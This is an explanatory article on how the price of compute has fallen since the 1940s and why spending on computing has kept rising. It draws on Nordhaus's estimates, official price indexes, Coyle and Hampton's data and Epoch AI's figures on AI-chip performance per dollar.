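# The falling cost of compute and why total spending on it has kept rising

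## What compute costs and how the cost is measured

Compute is the calculation that computer chips carry out, considered as a good that people can buy, rent and use up. Its price has fallen for some eighty years. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, Nordhaus (2007) estimated the cost of a fixed amount of computing power on the median machine of each period, in 2006 dollars. That cost fell by a factor of about 190 billion between the 1940s and 2000–2006, and further declines have since brought the total to more than a trillion. Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, knew of no other good or service with a comparable record.

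People have nevertheless spent more on computing. American private investment in computers and peripheral equipment rose from about $20 million in 1959 to $103 billion in 2000 and $271 billion in 2025, without adjustment for inflation, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Private fixed investment* series. The total for 2017 barely exceeded that for 2000, but by the second quarter of 2026 the bureau put the annual rate at $406 billion. The consultancy Gartner (2026) forecasts that worldwide spending on information technology, a far wider category that includes software, services and telecoms, will reach $6.37 trillion in 2026, 14.2% more than in 2025.

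Three claims about compute are easily confused: that it gets cheaper, that people use more of it, and that they spend more on it. Use has clearly grown. Nordhaus took the speed of a person calculating by hand as one unit, and estimated that the United States had about one unit of computing power for every hour worked in the middle of the twentieth century and about a trillion by 2005. Spending could have risen, fallen or stayed flat during this trillionfold rise in use, depending on how far the price fell.

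### Operations, chips and memory

Engineers count compute in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with decimals. FLOP/s measures speed, the number of these steps per second. A chip running at 10^15 FLOP/s performs 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour. Someone who buys the chip can use that speed for as long as the chip lasts, while someone who rents it for an hour pays for at most that many FLOP.

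Speed also depends on how many binary digits, or bits, the chip uses for each number. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* measures speed with 32-bit numbers, which are accurate to about seven digits. Many newer chips run much faster on shorter, less precise numbers, so part of a jump in advertised speed may come from lower precision. Epoch AI, a research organisation that compiles data on AI, corrects for this by multiplying each chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits used for each number.

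A computer's general-purpose processor is its central processing unit, or CPU. It runs the operating system and almost any other program, and it handles long chains of different instructions well. An accelerator does many similar calculations at once. The most common accelerator is the graphics processing unit, or GPU. According to *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023), chipmakers designed GPUs to render video, and machine-learning users took them up from around 2010. Google then introduced its Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) specifically for the matrix calculations in machine learning. An accelerator used for AI is also called an AI chip.

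Both kinds of processor need memory to hold the numbers they work on. DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) is the standard working memory of computers, phones and servers, and holds the programs and data in use. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of DRAM chips beside an accelerator, close enough to supply it with data very quickly. This matters for cost because an accelerator sits idle when it has no data to work on. The peak FLOP/s on a chip's specification sheet is therefore an upper limit. Epoch AI notes that the speed users get in practice can differ substantially from it, depending on memory, networking, software and the task.

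### Four prices of compute

"The price of compute" can mean at least four things, and they do not move together.

The purchase price per unit of performance is what a buyer pays for a chip or a computer, divided by its speed. Analysts usually report the inverse, price-performance, which is the FLOP/s that one dollar buys. Our World in Data divides each GPU's speed by its launch price, regardless of how many were sold. Epoch AI divides the total performance of all the AI chips sold in a quarter by what buyers spent on them, so popular chips count for more. Its prices cover only the accelerator, not the rest of the server, the building or the electricity.

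Official price indexes for whole computers have fallen far less than Nordhaus's estimates of the cost of computing power. In the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Private fixed investment, chained price index* series, the price of computers and peripheral equipment fell by a factor of about 750 between 1965 and 2003. Nordhaus's median cost of computing power fell by a factor of about 250 million between the 1960s and the period from 2000 to 2006. Only Nordhaus's figures are adjusted for inflation, but that explains only a small part of the gap.

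Nordhaus gave two reasons why his measure of computing costs differs from the official price index. Official statisticians price a computer's components and features, while he priced its speed at set tasks. Modern computers also do much besides calculate. In late 2005, an Intel Pentium 4 processor cost $218, while the Dell desktop containing it cost $809, with the difference going on disks, ports, software, assembly and a case. But he estimated that excluding such extras would change the annual fall over four decades only from 45% to 48%, which suggests that most of the disagreement comes from pricing parts instead of performance. The official index has hardly moved since 2010, and it rose 5% between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis.

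The rental price is what a customer pays to use a chip for an hour, usually through a cloud provider, a company that rents out its computers over the internet. It has to cover the server, the power, the building and the provider's profit as well as the chip. Nordhaus estimated an hourly cost from the purchase price by assuming a real interest rate of 10% a year, a loss of value of 10% a year and 2,000 hours of use a year, which makes each hour cost one ten-thousandth of the purchase price before running costs. The actual rent may be well above or below such an estimate because it also depends on how many customers want the chip at the time.

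The price of renting compute is hard to measure. A customer can rent a chip on demand at a posted hourly rate, or sign a contract for months or years at a privately negotiated price. Posted rates are easy to collect, but a provider may leave its rate unchanged for months after running out of chips to rent, and most of the business goes through contracts. *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, therefore uses a monthly survey of more than 100 providers, buyers and sellers to track the price of a one-year contract. The hardware behind a rental offer can also change, so Coyle and Hampton adjust Amazon's hourly cloud prices for improvements in the machines' performance.

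Providers of language models, the AI systems that read and write text, charge by the token. A token is a piece of text, often part of a word, and providers usually quote a price per million. SemiAnalysis paid about $5 per million on average for the billions of tokens it used in one week of early 2026. The chip cost of a token is the chip's hourly rent divided by the number of tokens it produces in that hour. For example, a chip that rents for $2.35 an hour and produces 1,000 tokens a second will produce 3.6 million tokens an hour, at a chip cost of about 65 cents per million. The customer's price also has to cover the provider's other costs and its profit. Faster output can lower the chip cost substantially. In May 2026, SemiAnalysis estimated that chips of Nvidia's Blackwell generation could produce 30 times as many tokens per second as its older Hopper chips had a year earlier.

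The price per token is a poor guide to what a piece of work costs, because a token from a strong model isn't equivalent to one from a weak model. To measure the price of a fixed quality of result, analysts pick a score on a benchmark, a standard test for AI models, and track the cost of reaching it. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that this price had fallen by a factor of five to ten a year for frontier models on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Chips have improved far more slowly, and better software accounts for some of the difference. Our World in Data notes that software and algorithms often bring substantial speedups independently of the hardware. This year's best results can still cost more to produce, even as last year's become much cheaper to match. Gundlach and colleagues stress that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks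 has required costlier models.

Purchase and rental prices for compute moved in opposite directions around the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips bought in 2025 delivered on average 91% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2024, as buyers moved to the Blackwell generation. Yet the price of a one-year contract for an H100, the main Hopper chip, rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis. The H100 had not become any faster, so a new renter paid almost 40% more for each calculation. Epoch AI's data end in December 2025 and cover only the first months of that rise, but the mechanism does not depend on the exact dates. Better engineering increases the performance per dollar of new chips, while the rent on existing chips depends on how many customers are competing for them. Rents can therefore rise while better chips are still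 on order.

### Growth rates, real prices and spending

A real price is a price adjusted for general inflation. The adjustment is small over a year or two but very large over eighty years. Between 2023 and 2025, performance per dollar in Epoch AI's series grew by 45% a year before adjusting for inflation and 49% a year after, because the dollar lost value.

Long-run trends are easier to compare as doubling times. If a quantity grows at a steady annual rate g, it doubles after t years, where (1 + g)^t = 2. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

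doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + g),

where ln is the natural logarithm and g is a fraction, so that 49% is 0.49. Replacing ln 2 with ln 10 gives the time for a tenfold rise. The table applies the formula to an early estimate from Nordhaus (2001), in *The Progress of Computing*, to the AI chips that buyers bought between 2023 and 2025, and to an older Epoch AI study of 470 GPU models.

| What grew | Growth per year | Doubling time | Tenfold time |
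|---|---|---|---|
| Computing performance, 1940–2001 (Nordhaus) | 55% | 1.6 years | 5.3 years |
| Performance per dollar of AI chips bought, 2023–2025 (Epoch AI) | 49% | 1.7 years | 5.8 years |
| FLOP/s per dollar of GPU models, 2006–2021 (Epoch AI) | about 33% | about 2.5 years | 8.2 years |

Any single figure for the long-run fall in price, including the trillion, depends heavily on what is counted, because modest differences between such rates compound into enormous ones. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* reports that since the 1940s, instructions per second per dollar grew tenfold roughly every five years, while FLOP/s per dollar grew tenfold roughly every 7.7 years. Over seventy years, the faster rate gives a hundred-trillionfold increase and the slower one about a billionfold.

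A 49% rise in performance per dollar is the same as a 33% fall in the price of performance, since 1/1.49 is about 0.67. Some economists report logarithmic rates instead. Nordhaus's 2007 paper uses natural logarithms, so a quantity that doubles in a year grows by 69%, because ln 2 is about 0.69, and a price that halves in a year falls by 69% rather than 50%. Coyle and Hampton use base-10 logarithms, so a decline they report as 9% a year is a fall in price of about 19%. Readers who mistake these for ordinary percentages will overestimate the price falls in Nordhaus's paper and underestimate those in Coyle and Hampton's.

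Spending is price multiplied by quantity. If the price of compute halves and buyers use three times as much, spending rises by 50%. If they use only 50% more, spending falls by 25%. Economists measure how strongly buyers respond with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in the quantity bought for each 1% fall in price. When the elasticity is above one, a price cut raises spending. At an elasticity of 1.5, for instance, a 1% price cut raises the quantity by 1.5%, so spending goes up slightly.

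## The price of a calculation from the 1940s to the 2010s

Nordhaus had to measure a clerk with a pencil, a 1909 adding machine and a 2006 Dell computer on the same scale to trace the price of a calculation back before the first computers. His final dataset covers 253 devices, from hand calculation and the abacus through mechanical and electromechanical calculators to computers made from relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and microprocessors.

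### One scale for clerks and computers

One unit of computer power is the speed of hand calculation, which means roughly adding two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplying them in 80 seconds. Nordhaus based this speed partly on a 1909 booklet by the Burroughs Adding Machine Company, in which a clerk took nine minutes to add a column of figures by hand and a minute and a half with a Burroughs machine.

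Until the Second World War, almost all commercial machines could only add, so Nordhaus compared them by the time they took over an addition. If a machine could not multiply, he assumed that its user added repeatedly. To link these machines to early computers he used a formula from Hans Moravec, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, which estimates how much information a machine produces per second:

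power = [6 + log₂(memory) + word length / 2] / [(7 × addition time + multiplication time) / 8]

The word length is the number of bits the machine handles at once. The denominator is the average time per operation in a workload with seven additions for every multiplication. A person calculating by hand takes 7 seconds per addition and 80 seconds per multiplication, so the average is (7 × 7 + 80) / 8, or about 16 seconds. Nordhaus then scaled the results so that hand calculation equals one.

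For computers from the mid-1940s to the early 1970s he used a similar formula by Kenneth Knight of the RAND Corporation, who had calibrated it to the performance of real machines on real programs. For more recent computers he used benchmark scores, the most important of which come from the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), a non-profit organisation whose tests include compressing files, playing chess and simulating the flow of fluids. Because benchmark scores are relative to a reference machine, Nordhaus could join one test to the next. One of these reference machines, the VAX 11-780 minicomputer, has about 150 million units of computer power on his scale.

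Small errors at each join in the linked series could add up over a trillionfold range. To check for this, Nordhaus timed a 1.7 GHz Dell computer, which took 60 seconds to do 100 billion multiplications and 315 seconds to do a trillion additions. Under Moravec's formula, those times made the Dell 470 billion times as fast as hand calculation, compared with 410 billion in the linked series. The two figures are close, but the check covers only arithmetic, not the more complicated work in modern benchmarks.

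Nordhaus then converted speed into cost. Under his assumptions about interest, loss of value and hours of use, a $1,000 computer costs 10 cents an hour. He added an estimate of running costs and divided the total by the number of calculations. The median machine of 2000–2006 performed about 840 billion standard calculations a second, so at 10 cents an hour, a million calculations would cost about three billionths of a cent.

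Finally, he adjusted for inflation by dividing by the price index for American GDP, which expresses every cost in 2006 dollars. He also calculated a version that divides by wages instead, which gives the hours of work needed to pay for a calculation. Dividing by wages avoids a small circularity, because a general price index includes the price of computers, and it compares the machine directly with the clerk it replaced.

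The data are much better after 1945 than before. US Army technical manuals describe the early electronic computers in detail. For the years before 1940, Nordhaus found information on 32 technologies, but considered the data on both price and performance reasonably reliable for only 12. Estimates for these pre-1940 machines can differ by a factor of three. This hardly affects a trillions-fold gain, but it makes the pace of progress before the war very uncertain.

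### The break in the 1940s

Nordhaus found that computing had improved on hand calculation by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion, depending on the measure. In his main results for 1850 to 2006, speed rose by a factor of about 2 trillion, calculations per inflation-adjusted dollar by about 7 trillion, and calculations per hour's wages by about 73 trillion. The last figure is the largest because wages rose about ten times as much as prices.

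Almost all of the fall in the cost of a calculation came after the start of the Second World War. The best earlier machines were only 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, and in Nordhaus's regression the real cost of a calculation fell by 0.6% a year before 1945, a rate statistically indistinguishable from zero. In a test for when the trend changed, 1944 fit best, though the neighbouring years fit almost as well. Engineers were then replacing mechanical calculators with machines that used relays and vacuum tubes, and developing the idea of a program stored in the computer's memory.

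Nordhaus's figure of 55% growth a year since 1940 comes from the first version of the study, published in 2001. In a revision of March 2002, Nordhaus put the rate close to 50%. The 2007 paper gives a logarithmic rate of 45% a year since 1945, equivalent to an ordinary annual rate of about 57%. The three estimates are therefore quite close, even though the number of machines rose from 187 in the second version to 253 in the third.

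The average conceals large differences between decades. The table converts the rates in Nordhaus's 2007 regression to ordinary percentages.

| Period | Fall in the real cost of a calculation, per year | Rise in calculations per dollar, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1945–1955 | 36% | 57% |
| 1955–1965 | 35% | 53% |
| 1965–1975 | 30% | 44% |
| 1975–1985 | 19% | 24% |
| 1985–1995 | 52% | 110% |
| 1995–2006 | 46% | 84% |

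Only the accelerations of 1945 and 1985 are clearly statistically significant. Nordhaus could not determine when the slowdown between them began or what caused it. The slowdown does show that progress can speed up again after a slower decade or two.

### Why official prices fell more slowly

After inflation, the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' price index for computers and peripherals fell by about 16% a year between 1990 and 2004, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' index for personal computers and workstations by about 27% a year from 1993 to 2004, and Nordhaus's estimate of the cost of a calculation by about 44% a year from 1990 to 2002. Part of the gap arises because the Bureau of Economic Analysis' index includes printers and storage devices, which became cheaper more slowly than computers.

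Most of the rest comes from how statisticians adjust for quality. Few computers stay on sale unchanged for long, so an index has to separate a change in price from a change in the product. A hedonic index does this with a regression, which estimates how much buyers pay for each feature. With performance as the only feature and two years of data, it takes the form

ln(price) = a + b × ln(performance) + d × (second year),

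where the last term equals one for computers sold in the second year and zero for those sold in the first. The coefficient b captures how much more a faster computer costs. The coefficient d captures how prices changed between the two years for a computer of the same performance. If d is −0.36, for example, the quality-adjusted price fell by 30%.

Official hedonic indexes used lists of components. The regression that the Bureau of Labor Statistics designed for desktop computers in 1999 included clock speed, memory, hard drive size and the presence of items such as a DVD drive or speakers, but no measure of how quickly the computer completed a task. If a better design made a computer faster without changing anything on the list, the index missed the improvement.

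The results of such regressions also depend on the choice of features. Nordhaus pointed to a careful study by Ernst Berndt, Zvi Griliches and Neal Rappaport, in which estimates of the annual fall in desktop computer prices between 1989 and 1992 ranged from 9.7% to 36.6%.

Nordhaus's own measure has the opposite weakness, because it counts little besides speed. His benchmarks also give exotic scientific tasks the same weight as common ones. When Nordhaus checked his series against WorldBench, a test based on ordinary personal-computer software, performance per dollar rose by 68% a year between 1992 and 2002, compared with 86% in his series. Over ten years, those rates compound to gains of about 180 times and 490 times. Even the lower rate is far above any in the official indexes for computers, so the official figures very probably understated the fall in the price of computing power. They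 may still have been a fair guide to the price of a whole computer, because much of a computer does no calculating.

### Smaller transistors, faster clocks and more cores

Calculations were becoming cheaper long before the microchip. Nordhaus estimates that the cost of a calculation fell by about 31% a year from 1945 to 1980 and by about 47% a year after that. The earlier decline came as computer makers moved from vacuum tubes to single transistors and then to integrated circuits, which hold many transistors on one piece of silicon.

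Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of components on a leading chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he lengthened the period to two years, although many accounts of Moore's law, including Nordhaus's, give 18 months. The law describes how many components fit on a chip, not speed or price. Between 1982 and 2001, computer power in Nordhaus's data grew 18% a year faster than Moore's law alone implies.

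Chipmakers count a new generation when the narrowest feature on a chip shrinks by 30%. Components shrink in both length and width, so each needs 0.7 × 0.7, or about half, of its former area. Twice as many then fit on the same piece of silicon, and each costs less as long as the silicon costs less than twice as much to process. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017) report in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* that Intel took an average of 2.9 years per generation until 1994 and 1.9 years from then until 2014. A component in 2014 took up roughly one 400,000th of the area it had needed in 1969.

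Smaller transistors also allowed faster clocks, the regular signals that set the pace of a chip's operations. The median clock speed of machines in Nordhaus's data rose from 25,000 cycles a second in the 1940s to 1.8 billion in 2000–2006. For decades this caused no great problem with heat, because a chip's power use depended on its area and not on the number of transistors in it. This relationship, called Dennard scaling, broke down around 2004. Clock speeds then stalled, because raising them further would have produced more heat than the chip could get rid of.

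Intel responded by placing several processors, or cores, on each chip. Extra cores help when a program can divide its work into parts that run at the same time, but they do little for a task whose steps must run in order. Byrne and colleagues found that annual growth in the SPEC scores of Intel's desktop chips slowed from 60% in the 1990s to 41% from 2000 to 2004 and 29% from 2004 to 2013, even on a version of the test that gives credit for extra cores. GPUs and other accelerators take parallel processing much further.

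### How much the decline slowed after 2000

Productivity growth weakened in many rich countries from the mid-2000s, and economists saw slower improvement in computers as one possible cause. To test whether improvement had slowed, Coyle and Hampton extended Nordhaus's method to 2022. They matched the SPEC scores of CPUs to the chips' inflation-adjusted prices and estimated a separate trend for each of three periods. SPEC publishes "speed" scores for the time a computer needs to finish one task, and "rate" scores for how much work it does when running many copies at once. Each type has separate versions for whole numbers and floating-point numbers, which makes four measures in all.

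The table converts their results from base-10 logarithms to ordinary percentages.

| Yearly fall in the real cost of computation | 2000–2005 | 2005–2015 | 2015–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPUs, many tasks, whole numbers | 44% | 22% | 11% |
| CPUs, many tasks, floating-point | 45% | 21% | 9% |
| CPUs, one task, whole numbers | 22% | 13% | 5% |
| CPUs, one task, floating-point | 30% | 17% | rise of 15% |
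| Average of the four CPU measures | 36% | 19% | 3% |
| GPUs (from 2006) | – | 28% | 17% |
| CPUs and GPUs combined | 36% | 19–21% | 4–17% |

Coyle and Hampton conclude that the cost of computation kept falling rapidly after 2000 and that the decline slowed only from the mid-2010s, a decade too late to explain weak productivity. Their CPU figures do not fit this timing well, because the average yearly fall roughly halved after 2005. That change is statistically significant for three of the four measures.

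The results depend heavily on which dates divide the periods, however. When Coyle and Hampton moved the breaks to 2006, 2013 and 2017, the average fall in CPU prices per calculation was 29% a year before 2006 and 25% a year from 2006 to 2013, a mild slowdown. Prices were then roughly flat until 2017 and fell by about 14% a year after that. These dates make their argument about productivity much stronger and make the late 2010s look like a partial recovery. With only about 200 to 300 price observations for each measure, the data are too sparse to establish exactly when the decline slowed.

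The kind of work makes a larger difference. Between 2000 and 2022, the cost of running many tasks at once fell almost a thousandfold, while the cost of completing a single task quickly fell a little more than tenfold. Both figures are for the same kind of chip, and they differ because chipmakers shifted from raising clock speeds to adding cores. A data centre that serves thousands of users gained from nearly all of that progress, much more than someone waiting for a program that could use only one core.

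Including GPUs makes the slowdown look smaller, but how much smaller depends on their share of all computing. There were no good data on that share, so Coyle and Hampton tried several assumptions. The combined cost fell by about 4% a year after 2015 if GPUs reached 5% of the total by 2022, and by about 17% if they reached 50%. The 17% decline is slightly faster than that of either CPUs or GPUs alone, because the index also falls when more of its weight moves to the chip whose relative cost has fallen further. That figure therefore depends on how quickly users switched to GPUs as well as how quickly the chips improved.

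Cloud prices show a similar slowdown. Coyle and Hampton tracked the hourly price of two popular sizes of Amazon cloud machine in the United Kingdom from 2010 to 2022, adjusted for inflation and for better hardware. The price fell fastest around late 2013, when new competitors entered the market, so competition may explain part of that fall. It fell more slowly from the mid-2010s. AI Impacts also found slower progress in the 2010s, with performance per dollar growing tenfold every 10 to 16 years (15% to 26% a year), compared with about every four years over the past quarter-century.

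The official American producer price index for microprocessors fell by only 6% a year between 2009 and 2013. Byrne and colleagues argue that a change in Intel's price lists had made the index unreliable. The index used a matched-model method, which follows the price of each product for as long as it stays on sale. Suppose a new chip costs $300, the same as an existing one, but is twice as fast. The index records the improvement as a fall in price if the maker cuts the old chip to $150, but it records no change if the maker keeps the old chip at $300 until withdrawing it.

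Intel cut the list price of every desktop chip it introduced in 2000 and 2001 within a year of release, but did so for only about 20% of those it introduced after 2009. It may have changed its strategy, or it may have given large customers discounts that the list did not show. Nobody outside the company had the data to tell. Byrne and colleagues built a hedonic index that adjusts for benchmark performance and relies on prices from early in each chip's life. The index fell by 42% a year between 2009 and 2013.

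That figure is sensitive to which features the regression includes. It uses the score for a single task, and using the score for many tasks instead gives a fall of about 30% a year. Adding the number of cores, clock frequency, on-chip memory, power use and graphics reduces the estimated fall to about 9% a year. In any one year, chips with higher single-task scores tend to have more of these other features too. A regression that omits them attributes their effect on price to the score, and so overvalues the next year's improvement in the score.

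Flamm (2019) found in *Measuring Moore's Law* that a small set of chip characteristics explains 99% of the differences in benchmark performance between processor models, and argued that any hedonic model should include them. Byrne and colleagues object that technical features can stop tracking performance when chip design changes, as clock speed did after 2004. Their own index based on such features slowed sharply from that year, much like the official one. But if Flamm's characteristics predict performance so well throughout the disputed years, poor tracking cannot be the main reason such indexes slowed.

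A simpler calculation gives a rate between the official 6% and the 42%. According to Byrne and colleagues, the average list price of newly introduced Intel desktop chips fell by 11% a year from 2000 to 2013, with no sign of a slowdown. Performance on many tasks rose by 29% a year from 2004. Together, these rates imply that a unit of performance became about 31% cheaper each year. This estimate is rough because it leaves out features such as built-in graphics and any change in the mix of cheap and expensive models. But new chips were becoming both faster and cheaper, which makes the official 6% very hard to accept. The 42% is probably too high, because it is based on a single score.

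The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *PPI Introduces Hedonic Price Estimation for Integrated Microcircuits Indexes* announced that the producer price index would use hedonic adjustment for desktop microprocessors from the January 2018 data. Adams and Sawyer (2024) point out in *Hedonic Price Indexes under Static Pricing* that the price of a processor now changes mostly when a new model replaces an old one. The choice of method therefore still matters, because the measured fall in price depends mainly on how much better statisticians judge the new model to be.

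## How much performance a dollar buys in AI chips

The price of a given amount of performance from AI chips, as from Intel's desktop processors, falls mostly when a new model replaces an old one. Estimates of the trend therefore depend on which models analysts include and how they weight them.

### GPU models released from 2006 to 2021

Epoch AI's earlier study merged two datasets of Nvidia, AMD and Intel products and counted each of its 470 GPU models once, regardless of how many were sold. Using theoretical speeds for 32-bit calculations, it estimated that performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.24 to 2.72 years.

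The dataset included 26 GPU models that researchers had used to train prominent machine-learning systems. Their performance per dollar doubled every 2.07 years, compared with 2.5 years for the full set, but the confidence interval ran from 1.54 to 3.13 years, so the difference could easily be chance. Even if the difference was real, it might only mean that laboratories had started to buy better GPUs. Epoch AI therefore considered the full set's figure the more reliable estimate of how fast the hardware itself was improving.

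Performance per dollar improved more slowly among the best-value GPUs. When Epoch AI included only the GPUs with the most FLOP/s per dollar in each month, the doubling time was 2.95 years, a statistically significant difference from the full set.

### AI chips bought from 2023 to 2025

Epoch AI estimated in August 2026 that performance per dollar rose 49% a year for the chips that buyers actually bought. The estimate covers 24 chips from the first quarter of 2023 to the last quarter of 2025. Its 90% confidence interval is 36% to 66% a year, which corresponds to a doubling every 1.4 to 2.3 years.

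The average for each quarter weights each chip's performance per dollar by its share of buyers' total spending that quarter. The table shows this calculation for the first and last quarters, with the performance per dollar of Nvidia's H100, at its 2025 price, set to one. The A100 is an older Nvidia chip, the GB200 and GB300 belong to the Blackwell generation, Amazon designed Trainium2, and Google designed the TPU v6e.

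| Quarter | Chip | Performance per dollar | Spending (billions of 2025 dollars) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | A100 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| | H100/H200 | 0.80 | 1.83 | 1.46 |
| | Other | 1.28 | 1.19 | 1.52 |
| | **All chips** | **0.92** | **3.78** | **3.47** |
| Q4 2025 | H100/H200 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| | GB200 | 1.76 | 15.51 | 27.30 |
| | GB300 | 2.33 | 32.03 | 74.63 |
| | Trainium2 | 4.38 | 1.34 | 5.87 |
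| | TPU v6e | 5.88 | 1.63 | 9.58 |
| | Other | 2.42 | 9.00 | 21.78 |
| | **All chips** | **2.32** | **60.12** | **139.77** |

Average performance per dollar rose about 2.5-fold over the two and three-quarter years between the first and last quarters, or 40% a year. Epoch AI's figure of 49% a year comes from a straight line fitted to the logarithms of all twelve quarterly averages. The fitted values rise from about 0.71 to about 2.14, so they triple over the period.

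The first quarter of 2023 lies well above the line because almost a third of spending went to the "other" chips, which were good value. Sales of the H100 then rose sharply, and the average fell to 0.87 in the next quarter. From that quarter to the end of 2025, the average grew 48% a year. The choice of starting quarter therefore explains nearly all of the gap between 40% and 49%. The fitted trend is the better summary because it depends less on any one quarter.

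Performance per dollar has grown unevenly, so neither rate describes a typical year. Until mid-2024, while most spending went to the H100, it grew by only about 6% a year. It then more than doubled between the third quarters of 2024 and 2025, from 1.03 to 2.27, as the two Blackwell chips went from nothing to 72% of spending. In the last quarter of 2025, when the switch to Blackwell was largely over, it rose by less than 3%.

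Very little of the gain came from price cuts on existing chips. Epoch AI assumes that the price of an H100 fell from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025, which, together with inflation, raised the chip's performance per dollar by a quarter. It uses a single price for every other chip, so its series would miss discounts on old models and surcharges during shortages.

Export rules also affected the average. Nvidia designed the H20 mainly for export under American limits on chip sales to China, and it offered about a third as much performance per dollar as the H100. The H20 accounted for 11% of spending in the first quarter of 2025, and without it the average would have been 1.75 instead of 1.60. H20 sales had stopped by the end of the year, which slightly increased the measured growth.

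The new doubling time of 1.7 years is shorter than the earlier 2.46, but this doesn't show that progress has sped up, because the studies measured different things. The earlier one gave each model equal weight, included gaming cards and measured 32-bit speed. The new one covers only AI chips, weights them by spending and measures their speed in their fastest number formats. Nvidia's flagship chips were also improving quickly well before 2023. After adjusting for inflation, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did at its launch in 2016 and has roughly 200 times the performance. It therefore delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar, which over nine years is also a gain of about 49% a year.

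### Shorter numbers, denser chips and larger packages

A much faster trend, "Huang's law", is named after Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive. According to its 2024 version, AI computing improved by a factor of 1,000 in eight years. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, object that this figure compares different kinds of arithmetic. The P100 at the start of the series performs 19 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers, and the B200 at the end performs 20,000 trillion with 4-bit numbers.

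Their figures make it possible to break the thousandfold gain into rough parts:

- Moving from 16 bits to 4 accounts for a factor of about four, because halving the length of the numbers roughly doubles a chip's speed.
- Sparsity accounts for a factor of two. This feature lets the chip skip zeros, but it works only if at least two of every four values are zero.
- The B200 joins two pieces of silicon, or dies, in one package where the P100 had one, for another factor of two.

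That leaves a factor of about 66, or 69% a year, for denser transistors, better circuit design and higher power use.

Shorter numbers help because they need less memory and the circuits that multiply them are smaller, so more circuits fit on a chip. Developers have gradually found ways to train and run AI models with less precise arithmetic. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), the usual formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, with little or no room to shrink further.

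Much of the improvement in circuit design came from tensor cores, which Nvidia introduced in 2017. An ordinary GPU core performs one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle. The first tensor cores performed 64 of each per cycle by multiplying two four-by-four grids of numbers and adding a third. Neural networks consist largely of such calculations. Del Sozzo and colleagues report that tensor cores and direct support for 16-bit numbers, which arrived a year earlier, together made 16-bit calculations roughly ten times faster.

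Transistors shrank over the same years. Nvidia's first data-centre GPUs used a standard 90-nanometre process, and its recent ones use a process that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC tailored to them. The dies also grew until they approached the largest area that chipmaking equipment can print at once, which is why Nvidia joined two of them for Blackwell. A second die doubles the chip's speed but also doubles the silicon it needs. Larger packages therefore account for much more of the rise in performance per chip than of the rise in performance per dollar. They also help explain why the chips have become so expensive and use so much power. Nvidia's best chip of 2025 uses 1,100 watts, compared with 171 watts for its best chip of 2007.

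Epoch AI corrects for shorter numbers by multiplying a chip's speed by the number of bits, which works as long as halving the bits doubles the speed. The correction works less well for the GB300. The closely related B300 performs 4,500 trillion operations a second with 8-bit numbers and about three times as many, 14,000 trillion, with 4-bit numbers, so its corrected speed is 36,000 trillion for 8-bit numbers and 56,000 trillion for 4-bit numbers.

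Epoch AI appears to use the 4-bit speed, since 200 times the P100's score (19 × 16, or 304) is about 61,000, which is much closer to the B300's 4-bit score than to its 8-bit one. Buyers whose models need 8-bit numbers would get about a third less from a GB300 than the series shows. Scoring the GB300 on 8-bit speed would lower the average for the last quarter of 2025 from 2.3 to about 1.9, and annual growth between the series' first and last quarters from 40% to about 30%. So a sizeable part of the measured gain since 2023 is available only to buyers who can use 4-bit arithmetic.

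Scientific users who need 64-bit arithmetic have done much worse. Nvidia has used space on its chips for tensor cores rather than 64-bit circuits, and the 64-bit speed of its top chips has fallen since the H100 of 2022. By 2025, AMD's best data-centre GPU was 63 times as fast as Nvidia's on 64-bit calculations.

### Computing speed has outgrown memory

Del Sozzo and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology collected data on 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs released between 2007 and 2025. They fitted an exponential trend to each characteristic, and a separate trend to each characteristic divided by launch price. Memory bandwidth in the table is the amount of data a chip can move to or from its memory each second.

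| Characteristic | Growth per year | Doubling time | Growth per dollar, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed with 16-bit numbers | 62% | 1.43 years | 41% |
| Speed with 32-bit numbers | 51% | 1.67 years | 31% |
| Memory size | 23% | 3.29 years | 9% |
| Memory bandwidth | 23% | 3.41 years | 8% |
| Launch price | 15% | 5.03 years | – |

The speeds exclude gains from sparsity, and the prices are not adjusted for inflation. Nvidia seldom publishes prices for these products, and large customers negotiate their own, so the per-dollar calculations omit about a third of the GPUs.

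The 41% for 16-bit speed is well above the 30% that Epoch AI found in earlier studies of machine-learning hardware. Those studies covered a wider range of devices, many of them seldom used, and analysed tensor cores separately from ordinary cores. Del Sozzo and colleagues use tensor-core speeds as soon as a chip has tensor cores, so their figure includes the jump in speed that those cores brought. Their method is better for someone who buys GPUs to run neural networks, since tensor cores do most of that work, but it would overstate the gain for a program that cannot use them.

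Whatever the exact rate for arithmetic, memory has improved far more slowly. At the rates in the table, 16-bit speed per dollar doubles about every two years, while memory bandwidth per dollar takes about nine years to double.

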